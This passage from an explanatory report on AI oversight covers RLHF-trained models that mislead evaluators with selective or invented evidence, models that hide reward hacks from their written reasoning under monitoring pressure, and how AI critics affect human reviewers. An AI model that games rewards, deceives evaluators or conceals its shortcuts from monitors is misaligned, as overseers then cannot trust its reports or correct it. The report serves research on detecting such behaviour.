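Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

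In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast serious doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage, and that the model in training received only a short part of it. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

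They then retrained with the general reward, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original set-up. When they reintroduced the missing-passage problem but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, but it also didn't fall as the reward rose. They also found that the programming set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

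Chandna and colleagues retrained in only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so the original result that people accepted more of these models' wrong answers still stands. But it is now doubtful that a normal, competently run training process would produce such models. The flaw in the set-up also fits Lang and colleagues' argument, because a judge that can't see the passage can only reward how an argument sounds. The human evaluators had a milder form of the same problem. They had three minutes, but an average passage was about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at a normal speed.

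Real errors from an older version of the policy are usually good ones to plant when testing reviewers, but they will make the review look better than it is if a newer version's errors are more convincing. In the programming task, evaluators caught about 70% of the wrong programs from before training and 52% of those from after it. A team that had planted only the older ones would have overestimated its recall by about 18 points. It should also plant confirmed errors from the current version, and compare changes in approval with something reviewers don't control, such as hidden tests. Giving some reviewers unlimited time would show how many errors they miss because of the time limit.

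### When the reasoning leaves out the error

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), a second language model looked for *reward hacking*, where an agent takes a shortcut that earns reward without doing the task properly. This monitor was far more effective when it had the agent's reasoning than when it had only the actions and outputs. Reading the reasoning only helps if the agent mentions the shortcut there.

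Training can make a model less likely to mention its reward hacks in its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which training put direct pressure on that reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common.

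Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

The model would be cheating more, and the number of hacks it didn't mention would have quadrupled. But a reviewer who counted only the hacks it mentioned would report a 10% improvement, and one who searched for suspicious words might report a much bigger one.

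This was one small run that did not go into any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Omissions can also have other causes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models learned to cheat while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. This happened when training included a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. The penalty may have favoured honest-sounding reasoning because it was closer to what the model had written before.

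A team can check for omitted reasoning by giving the same runs to a second reviewer who sees the actions and results but not the reasoning. Neither reviewer should see the other's answers. Suppose the reviewer with the reasoning finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The 4 errors found only by the second reviewer are worth checking first, because the reasoning may have omitted them or made them seem justified.

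The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. The first reviewer found 12 errors, including 6 of the second reviewer's 10, or 60%. If the first reviewer also found 60% of all errors, there are 12 / 0.6 = 20 in total. The two reviewers found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. This assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently, which they often don't. For example, if neither can see failed installations, those errors add nothing to the estimate, however often they happen. The true number of missed errors is likely higher.

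### What an AI critic adds

An AI critic is a language model that reads an agent's work and lists possible problems for a person to consider. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. For part of the training data, people inserted bugs and then described them, so the researchers knew what the critic should find.

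The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the contractors helped mainly by filtering out false alarms. In code with naturally occurring errors, judges preferred the critic's comments to a human reviewer's 63% of the time, though this doesn't show that the comments they preferred were correct.

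In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied how to present AI assistance to people checking facts in AI-written answers. The assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only the search results and evidence it had found led to more appropriate trust. This fits the earlier finding that explanations helped most when they gave reviewers something to check.

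Newer critics can find serious problems in much harder work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on each of two research questions taken from unpublished papers. Researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a separate agent that saw only the finished paper.

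| Expert's criticism | Criticism in the agent's own final review |
|---|---|
| The personality traits under study looked hand-picked | The traits were hand-picked and made the test as easy as possible |
| One measure might be circular | A fixed word list might measure the topic instead of wordiness |
| A few failed attempts can't show that no method works | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
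| The paper adds little to existing work | It largely confirms what people already expected |

The agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the experts' main objections but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a different research design. Both agents also gave too much weight to one lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

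A human reviewer could have the same difficulty with a long list. Suppose a critic raises 30 points, 3 of them serious, and the reviewer has time to check 10. If the order is random, the reviewer will check one serious point on average and has a 28% chance of checking none. A critic that ranked its points well would make all three easy to find, so a test of critics should measure how high they rank serious errors as well as whether they list them.

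These case studies can't show how often the AI reviewers raise false alarms, because both papers were bad. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected them too. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and nobody compared people working with and without a critic. But false alarms are still a problem for recent models. Shen and colleagues found that two AI judges reported mistakes in most of the successful runs they read.

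### Testing the reviewer and the critic together

A critic can increase the number of errors that reviewers find while making them worse at finding the ones it misses. The total hides this, as in the following invented test with 100 planted errors and 100 acceptable actions:

| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Found, of 70 errors the critic flags | 35 | 63 |
| Found, of 30 errors the critic misses | 15 | 9 |
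| All errors found | 50 | 72 |
| Acceptable actions reported as errors | 5 | 12 |

The critic is useful because it raises reviewers' recall from 50% to 72%. But on the errors the critic misses, their recall falls from 50% to 30%, because they stop looking carefully where it has flagged nothing. Precision also falls, from 91% (50/55) to 86% (72/84). In ordinary use, precision would be much lower with or without the critic, since real errors are far rarer than in this test.

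The drop in the second row matters most for finding blind spots, because a critic built on the same model as the agent may fail to recognise the same situations, leaving only the reviewer to catch them. A critic that reads only the agent's log is also no better than a person at detecting a hidden installation failure. The critic needs the full record and should ideally be built on a different model.

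To run such a test, a team can randomly assign clips to review with or without the critic, and plant some errors that the critic is known to miss. The team should also insert a few false criticisms and count how many the reviewers accept. As with any explanation, reviewers can save their own judgement before they see the critic's. The team can then count how often the critic changed a wrong answer to a right one, and how often it did the reverse. Saving judgements first also avoids the false agreement that model-written drafts can create.

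If the test shows that reviewers rely on the critic too much, the team could hide its verdicts and show only the evidence, such as the error output of a failed command. The team should still give reviewers some randomly chosen clips without any help, and not tell them which ones. Otherwise, it will have no current measure of what reviewers can find on their own.
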